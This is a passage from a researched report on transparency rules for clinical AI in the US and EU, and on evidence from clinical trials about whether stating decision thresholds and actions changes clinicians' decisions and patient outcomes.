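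Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, checked what was reported about 691 FDA-cleared AI devices. The study design was missing for 323 devices, the training sample size for more than half, and demographic information for 660. Results on patient outcomes were reported for only three.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the device summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. Only 16.7% of the devices had a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer agrees with the FDA in advance how it may update the software. Without such a plan, a hospital has less warning of changes that could affect the threshold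 it uses.

None of these figures measures the share of summaries that state a threshold. The sensitivity and specificity results are the closest substitute, but a manufacturer can report both without the threshold that produced them. Counting intended-use statements would also tell auditors little. US rules require one in the summary for 510(k) clearance, the FDA's most common route to market, so nearly every summary should have one. Auditors would learn more by checking whether the statement names a decision and a user.

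Europe has no equivalent public record for most clinical AI. The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices, which leaves out most diagnostic software. The audit of 139 European radiology products by van Leeuwen and colleagues is therefore a useful guide to what buyers can expect. They found seven complete statements of intended use.

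### The US rule on source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) credits ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, with creating the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. From January 2025, vendors of certified software had to provide a set of 31 "source attributes", also called a model card, for each predictive tool they supplied with the software.

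The rule, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), overlaps heavily with TRIPOD+AI item 3b and SPIRIT-AI item 6a (i). Its attributes include the tool's intended use, intended patients and intended users, and whether the tool informs, augments or replaces clinical management. They also include known risks, unsuitable settings, the type of output and measures of validity. Vendors could mark some information as unavailable, such as the results of external validation, but not the intended use.

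None of the 31 attributes is a decision threshold or the action that should follow an output, so a vendor could comply fully by describing its product as a prediction of sepsis that informs ward nurses. However, the software had to let certain users add their own attributes, so a hospital could have recorded its threshold and procedure next to the vendor's information.

ONC has withdrawn the requirement. Its proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to a February letter from the California Attorney General (2026), which compared the model card to a nutrition label. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 but still drops the model card. The rule also ends vendors' duties to manage the risks of predictive tools and to keep the source attributes up to date, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic,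 2026).

HTI-5 came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The old duty therefore applies for a few more weeks. After that, a US hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them in its contract. HTI-1 never covered thresholds or actions, so the hospital should ask for those as well as the 31 attributes.

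### The FDA's guidance on decision support

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes this condition and explains that guidance issued on 6 January 2026 replaced the FDA's 2022 interpretation of the law.

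The basis for a recommendation is different from the action that should follow it. A developer could help a nurse check a sepsis estimate by listing the vital signs behind it, but still not give a threshold or name the person to call.

Under its new guidance, the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Some of these products may therefore reach hospitals without an FDA review or a public summary, although a clinician given only one option has particular reason to want the evidence behind it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the FDA did not seek public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

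### Duties in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose much as UK law does, but adds the manufacturer's clinical evaluation to the documents that establish it. The instructions for use must specify the indications, patients and intended users, and describe the device's performance and any special training users need. The regulation doesn't expressly require a decision threshold or a procedure for each output.

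The EU AI Act goes somewhat further. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must cover its intended purpose, its accuracy, circumstances that could affect its performance, and measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also help the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 26 requires that organisation to follow the instructions.

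Article 13 does not mention thresholds either. But a hospital can hardly interpret an alarm without knowing what triggers it, so a manufacturer that left out the threshold would have trouble arguing that its instructions were adequate. The argument that the instructions must also name an action is weaker, because "use it appropriately" could mean only "consider the result alongside other findings".

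These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as their starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers will need to check which date is in force when planning.

| Source of the duty | Position in December 2026 | Intended use | Threshold | Action after each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
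| HTI-1 source attributes | Ends on 28 December 2026 | Required | Not required | Not required |
| US condition for exempt decision support | Current, with new FDA guidance | Determines whether the software is exempt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Required | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Not yet applicable to medical devices | Required | Arguably implied | Only in general terms |
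| SPIRIT-AI 11a (vi) | A guideline, not a law | Covered by 6a (i) | In the explanation | Required |

A protocol that follows SPIRIT-AI will therefore contain instructions that none of these laws clearly requires a manufacturer to pass on. Trial investigators who work with a manufacturer could ask it to include the procedure in the product's instructions for use.

### The case against disclosure

Vendors and regulators have raised several objections to disclosure, and some are stronger than others.

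Lu and colleagues think companies' wish to protect their intellectual property may explain why the briefs rarely reported a model's coefficients. That wish is a real obstacle to the full description that TRIPOD+AI item 22 covers, but it is a poor reason to withhold a threshold or an action. A competitor can't rebuild a model from an instruction like "call the doctor at 10%", and anyone who works on the ward can see what staff do after an alert.

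The workload is a better objection. Developers have long worried about the scope of the transparency rules and the time allowed to meet them, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. Lu and colleagues also consider 220 items a burden for developers and overwhelming for users. They recommend that guideline developers work with vendors to identify the items that are feasible to report and necessary for deciding whether to use a model. The US government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate covers the whole rule, so the cost of the model cards can't be worked out from it.

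ONC also argued that the cards did little good. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers are the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety.

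The commenters have the stronger argument. HTI-1 required access only for "a limited set of identified users", so many bedside clinicians may never have been able to open a card. How often clinicians opened the cards is therefore weak evidence of their value to a purchasing committee. FDA review is also only a partial substitute for the cards because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, it does not cover many of the tools inside health records. But ONC is probably right that 31 attributes are of little use to a nurse mid-shift, and opponents of HTI-5 have not shown that the cards changed what hospitals bought.

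Vendors can also argue that the threshold is the hospital's choice, as Epic did after the Michigan study. That is a good reason not to impose a single value, but a vendor can still list the thresholds it has tested, with the missed cases and false alarms at each, and the intended action and users.

### Labels for clinicians

A short label is the obvious way to reach people who will not read a paper or a 31-part card. The best-known design is the Model Facts label, which Sendak and colleagues proposed in 2020. Like the information supplied with a medicine, it has sections on what the model does, how well it performs, how to use it and when not to use it.

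Lu and colleagues included this label among their 15 guidelines. Epic's briefs reported an average of 74% of the label's applicable items, a higher share than for any other guideline. The label was also the only guideline with a fully completed example for a model that a health system had put into use. But when Lu and colleagues sorted the guidelines' items by stage of a model's life, none of the label's items fell under designing the deployment or carrying out the workflow. The other guidelines had two such items between them, compared with 104 on developing the model.

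A clinician's label should therefore start with the action. For the ward sepsis model, with invented performance figures, it might read:

> This sepsis estimate (version 3.2) is for nurses on adult general wards. At 10% or more, call the duty doctor within 15 minutes, unless the patient is already receiving treatment for sepsis or has declined it. From 5% to under 10%, repeat the vital signs within one hour. Below 5%, continue the usual observations. If there is no estimate, use the early warning score and report the fault. On our wards, about one in six calls is for a patient who has sepsis, and the estimate misses about four in ten sepsis cases. Call the doctor whenever you are worried, whatever the estimate.

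The hospital's committee would keep a longer document with the reason for the 10% threshold, the results at other thresholds, and the date of the next check. If the hospital changed the threshold or updated the software, the same person should revise both this document and the label, so that the label still describes the system in use.

ONC observed that clinicians seldom opened the model cards, but this doesn't show whether they would understand a label if they read it. A hospital can get more clinicians to read the label by putting its text inside the alert. It can test whether they understand the label with a small study before launch. For example, it could give 40 nurses the same six cases, including one with a missing estimate and one patient already on antibiotics for sepsis, and show the label to a random half of them. If the nurses who saw the label did not choose the planned action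 more often, the hospital would need to rewrite the label.

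## Whether stated actions and thresholds change clinical decisions

A nurse who has read and understood the label for the ward sepsis model may still not call the doctor, and the doctor's visit may not help the patient. For a reporting guideline to improve care, five things have to happen:

1. Authors write fuller reports because of the guideline.
2. Somebody specifies the system better as a result, for instance by settling on a threshold and an action.
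3. The instructions reach the people who use the system.
4. Those people make different decisions.
5. Patients do better because of those decisions.

No study described here tests the whole chain. Such a study would compare AI systems whose evidence was well reported with systems whose evidence was poorly reported, and measure how clinicians used them or how patients fared. Most of the evidence below concerns the last two links and comes from experiments that changed what clinicians saw. This evidence is indirect because the instructions in those experiments did not come from a checklist.

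### A risk with and without a recommended treatment

Many patients feel sick or vomit after an operation, and anaesthetists can give drugs to prevent it. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares two studies of a model that predicts this problem, both done at the same university hospital in Utrecht, the Netherlands. In one study anaesthetists saw only the patient's predicted risk, and in the other they also saw a recommended treatment.

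The risk-only study, *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (2014), was a randomised trial with 79 anaesthetists and 12,032 patients. Anaesthetists in the intervention group saw each patient's predicted risk on screen throughout the operation. They had training on the model and on how well the drugs work, but nobody told them how many drugs to give at a particular risk.

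They gave about twice as many preventive drugs as their colleagues (rate ratio 2.0, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4) and matched the number more closely to the risk. Yet the trial found no clear benefit to patients. Within 24 hours, 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, against 43% in the comparison group (odds ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.1).

*Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) then studied 1,483 patients before and after the hospital added a treatment recommendation to the predicted risk. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients 0.5 more drugs on average, and the odds of nausea or vomiting fell by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 0.43 to 0.83). If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, as in the earlier trial, an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower that to about 31%.

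This is the best evidence that naming an action matters, but it is weaker than it looks. The recommendation study was not randomised, so another change at the hospital may explain the fall in nausea. Of its 42 attending anaesthetists, 34 had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results, which may have made them readier to prescribe. It covered only inpatients, while the earlier trial included day patients. Both studies compared the model with usual care, so nobody has randomised anaesthetists between the risk alone and the risk with a recommendation. However, nausea fell more in high-risk patients (odds ratio 0.45), as expected if the recommendations caused the fall.

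Interviews and a survey suggest why showing the risk alone achieved so little. Anaesthetists found it hard work to turn a percentage into a treatment, particularly in a busy operating theatre, where they usually decide by intuition. A recommendation addresses that difficulty directly. In the risk-only trial, anaesthetists mostly stopped at two drugs for high-risk patients, although four preventive measures were available and more than two may have been justified. The model's moderate accuracy (a c statistic of 0.68) may also have limited the benefit, and so may the drugs' weaker effect in ordinary patients than in trials. Kappen and colleagues don't think a recommendation is always necessary, and expect a bare probability to be easier to use where clinicians already reason with probabilities.

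### When the advice is wrong

If people follow instructions, they will follow bad ones too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this online with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

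One group received no AI advice. The others received advice from a language model that the researchers had either trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men or left unbiased. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag for risk of violence. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means the advice made no difference to whether people called the police.

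| Advice to call the police | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 2.87 (1.95 to 4.21) |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 3.82 (2.66 to 5.48) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43) |

Clinicians followed the biased model's recommendations as readily as the unbiased model's. As a result, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Clinicians who saw flags or no advice showed no significant disparity. However, the flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model.

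For clinicians, the experiment provides stronger evidence on whether they followed the advice than on the disparities, where the confidence intervals for recommendations and flags overlap. The calls were also invented, and participants had only two options. The experiment is a reason to be careful about displaying commands when nobody has checked the model for bias. It is not a reason to omit an output-to-action procedure, since a flag also needs one, such as "The doctor reads the flag after examining the patient and decides whether to act."

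Whether a more persuasive instruction does good depends on how many of the alerts are correct. As a rough example, suppose 100 sepsis alerts tell nurses to call a doctor, and 30 are for patients who have sepsis. New wording raises the share that nurses act on from 40% to 70%, for true and false alerts alike. This produces 9 more useful calls and 21 more needless ones. If the benefit of one useful call equals the harm of four needless ones, the net gain is 9 − 21/4, or about four useful calls. But if only 12 alerts are correct, as with the Epic model at Michigan, there are 3.6 more useful calls and 26.4 more needless ones, a net loss equal to three useful calls. The new wording helps only if the share of correct alerts is above *H* / (*H* + *B*), which is 20% here, where *H* is the harm of a needless call and *B* is the benefit of a useful one. The same formula sets the decision threshold.

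The calculation assumes that people can't tell good advice from bad, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions and made the first ten correct to win the readers' trust, so these figures probably overstate the effect in practice. Still, the output was only a category with no instruction attached, so leaving out the action doesn't by itself protect against a wrong output.

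*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) suggests the opposite. Clinicians got a recommended treatment, a list of options to consider, a list of options to avoid, or no advice.

| Advice | Odds ratio for a good decision, compared with no advice |
|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) |
| Options to consider | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) |
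| Options to avoid | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) |

The most directive format did best, although its advantage over no advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.077, presumably corrected for multiple comparisons while the interval was not). Clinicians who always followed the recommendations would have done poorly, but those who saw them evidently rejected some of the bad ones.

Physicians were also selective in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026). Their plans for written cases met 50.5% of guideline recommendations before they saw an AI system's suggestions and 70.0% after. One physician rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. But physicians left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of the familiar primary care cases and only 7.5% of the specialist ones, so they may rely on AI more in cases where they are less able to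 spot its mistakes.

The timing of the advice also affects clinicians' decisions, which supports specifying in a protocol when they see it. Some designers withhold a recommendation until the user has made a provisional decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes this as a way to influence whether people accept the recommendation. However, delaying the advice can lead to worse decisions when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps than those who saw it second. The AI on its own scored at least as well as either group.

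### Alerts for acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It often causes no symptoms, so doctors miss it, but hospital software can detect it from a routine blood test. Researchers have tested alerts for it that range from giving no advice to giving a personal treatment plan. These trials are useful here because most of the alerts use a fixed rule rather than AI, so the output is fairly reliable and the trials differ mainly in what clinicians are told to do.

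The earliest randomised trial tested an alert alone in 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania. It changed neither care nor outcomes, according to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*. Three larger trials followed, all involving a research group at Yale:

- Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert with a link to a menu of tests. Staff learned how the alert worked but got no advice on treatment.
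- Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested an alert that prompted doctors to stop three classes of drug that may harm the kidneys.
- Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, in *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024), had a doctor and a pharmacist write recommendations for each patient within an hour of the injury being detected.

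| Trial | Patients | Change in care | Worsening injury, dialysis or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2021: alert and menu | 6,030 | Fluids ordered for 38.4%, against 34.8% with usual care | 21.3%, against 20.9% |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2023: drugs to stop | 5,060 | At least one drug stopped in 61.1%, against 55.9% | 23.1%, against 25.3% |
| Aklilu and colleagues: personal recommendations | 4,003 | 33.8% of recommendations carried out, against 24.3% | 19.8%, against 18.4% |

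Care changed somewhat more in trials that gave more specific advice, though the trials measured different things. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that an alert with a care bundle (a set of recommended steps) changed treatment without improving outcomes in 2,208 patients in China.

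An alert with no advice may even do harm. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the 2021 trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% in the usual care group. Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and the two had only 765 patients, so chance may have contributed to the difference. The measured changes in care did not explain the deaths, nor does the trial show that less specialised staff needed clearer instructions.

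*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and compared alerts that came with recommendations or a care bundle with alerts that did not. With recommendations, the risk that the injury would get worse was 15% lower than without an alert (risk ratio 0.85, 0.77 to 0.93), and the difference between the two kinds of alert was statistically significant (p = 0.03). However, only five of the studies measured worsening, and only one of those, the 2021 trial, tested an alert without recommendations. Two of the other four were not randomised, and results across the five differed significantly between randomised and non-randomised designs. Part of the apparent benefit of stating an action could therefore come from weaker study design. Recommendations made no significant difference to deaths, dialysis or recovery.

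#### Acting on a prediction

All these alerts came after the injury had begun. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, used a machine learning score to find patients before an injury began. At a score of 0.01 or more, patients in the intervention group saw a kidney specialist, who gave structured advice and spoke to the ward team within six hours. Among the trial's 180 patients, kidney function was no better in the intervention group than in the usual care group. An injury developed in 42% of the intervention group and 36% of the usual care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

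The model worked about as well as expected, with 16% of the patients developing a moderate or severe injury against a predicted 12%. The weak point was that ward teams in the intervention group fully followed only 41% of the specialists' advice on drugs, fluids and blood pressure. They followed 68% in the usual care group, where specialists came only once there was a problem.

The threshold may have contributed. Churpek and colleagues explain that they chose 0.01 to make enrolment easier while still selecting patients at increased risk. This is the kind of explanation expected under TRIPOD+AI item 15, and it shows that they did not set the threshold by weighing harms and benefits. At a higher threshold of 0.057, about a quarter of patients had a moderate or severe injury. Ward teams might have taken advice about those patients more seriously, but only 16 of the 180 scored that high, so the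 trial can't show whether they would have.

Churpek and colleagues contrast their result with BigpAK-2, a 2025 trial by Zarbock and colleagues. The trial randomised 1,180 patients whose urine tests after surgery showed a high risk of kidney injury to a care bundle or usual care. Staff delivered the bundle to 47% of patients in the bundle group and 5% in the usual-care group. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 14.4% of the bundle group and 22.3% of the usual-care group. Since every patient had a positive test, the benefit came from the bundle rather than the prediction. This large increase in effective care reduced injuries even though fewer than half of the patients assigned to the bundle received it.

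#### Why changed decisions may not help patients

In the 2023 trial, doctors in the usual care group already stopped anti-inflammatory painkillers in 79% of patients, so the alert had little room to raise that rate. The alert had more effect on certain blood pressure drugs, which doctors stopped in 71% of patients with the alert and 62% without it, but those patients did no better. Stopping these drugs may have harms that cancel out the benefits. Outcomes did improve in patients taking acid-reducing drugs, but stopping the drugs accounted for only about a tenth of the effect. The rest, if it was real, came from something else that the alert led doctors to do.

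Outcomes can also improve when the measured clinical decision does not change. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* reports a randomised trial by Huang and colleagues with 19,785 hospital patients, in which an AI system texted doctors about those at high risk of a blood clot. The rate of clots fell by 46%, or 0.23 percentage points, but the share of patients who received appropriate prevention did not rise. More patients were given mechanical devices such as compression equipment, and drug treatment was more intensive, so doctors may have treated about the same number of patients more effectively. Anyone who checked only whether patients received appropriate prevention would have concluded that the system had failed.

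Some systems have changed both care and outcomes. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, finds better results for AI that is part of the clinical workflow than for passive alerts. In one of its studies, with 6,848 pneumonia patients, decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. In another, prompts based on a machine learning model were associated with a rise in documented conversations about serious illness, from 3.4% to 13.5%. Systems built into the workflow usually have clearer instructions, but they also have more training, staff time and management support, so these results can't be credited to the instructions.

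### Why people ignore clear instructions

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts stop responding to them. Aklilu suggested it as a possible reason earlier kidney alerts failed, according to Healio's *kidney care recommendations not alerts increased best practices for hospitalized adults* (2024). This is plausible because the 2021 trial generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 each. However, half of the patients were in the usual care group, where the software logged alerts without showing them.

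Fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Aklilu and colleagues replaced the generic alert with advice that a doctor and a pharmacist wrote for each patient, and clinicians still carried out only a third of it within 24 hours. Churpek and colleagues suspect that ward teams see advice as less urgent when the patient is not yet ill. Clinicians may also have good reasons not to follow advice. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did not recall most of the women the software flagged for recall, and the overall results were still good.

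Lack of staff is another likely cause, but none of these trials measured whether clinicians had time to respond. A hospital can estimate this if the procedure states who does what. Suppose the ward sepsis model flags 24 patients a day at the 10% threshold and a doctor needs 20 minutes to examine each one, or eight hours in total. If doctors have only four hours to spare, they will miss the 30-minute limit for many patients, however clear the instructions are. The hospital would do better to raise the threshold or have someone else do the first examination.

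### Do checklists just invite box-ticking?

Busy authors can fill in a checklist mechanically. They might write "clinicians will use the output to support decisions", put the page number next to item 11a (vi), and change nothing about the system. The completed checklist could then do harm by reassuring a reviewer who would otherwise have asked questions.

The usual reply is that writing the procedure early forces a team to make design choices while it can still change them. A team writing "the nurse calls the duty doctor within 15 minutes" is likely to ask whether there is a duty doctor at night.

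There is only circumstantial evidence for either view. In the audit of generative AI trials, none of the nine reports that declared CONSORT-AI satisfied the item on poor-quality input. That looks like box-ticking, but the item is also a poor fit for chatbots. The Utrecht and Yale trials give some support to the reply. Both groups of researchers first tested an output without treatment advice, found that it did not help patients, and then tested one that named an action. If writing a procedure had led them to the second design at the start, they would have avoided trials with thousands of patients.

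But answering item 11a (vi) might not have changed the Utrecht team's design. The team left the number of drugs to the anaesthetists on purpose, and "the anaesthetist decides how many drugs to give" would have been an acceptable answer to much of the item. Churpek and colleagues give the threshold, the specialist's task, the time limit and the status of the advice, which is most of what the item covers, and ward teams still ignored much of the advice. A written procedure lets others criticise a design choice, but somebody still has to do so. The case for writing the procedure down is therefore more convincing when a clinician from outside the team reads the draft than when authors complete the checklist on the day they submit the paper.

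An ethics committee could test the reply with few resources. It could ask a random half of the teams planning AI trials to submit a full output-to-action procedure with their first draft, and the other half to submit only the usual documents. It would then count how many teams in each group changed the threshold, the action or the staffing before enrolling their first patient.

### A study that could settle the matter

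A decisive study would have to vary the information that hospitals receive about an AI system while keeping the system the same. It should also involve an action known to work, since otherwise a negative result might only mean that the action was ineffective. Care after major surgery is a good candidate because of the BigpAK-2 results. The study could randomise hospitals that are about to install the same model for predicting kidney injury to one of three arms.

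| Arm | What the hospital receives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary documents | The vendor's usual summary and settings guide |
| Full report | The same documents, plus a report that meets TRIPOD+AI and a procedure that meets SPIRIT-AI 11a (vi) |
| Built-in procedure | Everything in the full report arm, with the threshold, action and time limit also shown in the alert, and training for staff |

Comparing the first two arms would show whether better information changes care when each hospital decides how to use it. Comparing the last two would show whether somebody has to bring the information to the bedside. For three months before the launch, the software would calculate scores at every hospital without showing them, so each hospital could serve as its own control. Kappen and colleagues recommend such a baseline because clinicians already adjust treatment to risk without a model.

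The main outcome would be moderate or severe kidney injury within a week of surgery. The researchers would also count how many high-risk patients received the care bundle in time, and how many low-risk patients received it needlessly. They could use simulated cases to see how staff respond to wrong outputs, since planting errors in real patients' records would be unethical.

The main difficulty is the number of patients a trial would need. In BigpAK-2, delivery of the bundle rose by 42 percentage points and injuries fell by 7.9. If a full report raised delivery by 15 points, and the benefit were proportional, injuries would fall by about 2.8 points, from 22.3% to 19.5%. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 3,300 patients per arm if researchers randomised patients individually. Randomising hospitals would take many more, because patients at the same hospital tend to receive similar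 care. The Utrecht team raised its target from 295 patients per group to 5,430, about 18 times as many, to allow for similar treatment among patients of the same anaesthetist. Those patients were treated less similarly than the team had planned for, and a factor of 4.5 would have been enough. Multiplying 3,300 by these two factors gives roughly 15,000 to 60,000 patients per arm, spread over dozens of hospitals.

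Hospitals in the ordinary documents arm might also write good procedures or find the published report, which would shrink the difference further. A smaller study could use delivery of the bundle as its main outcome. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% would take fewer than 100 patients per arm, before allowing for clustering. Researchers would then have to infer the benefit to patients from BigpAK-2, which would be safe only if the model picked out the same kind of patient as the urine test.
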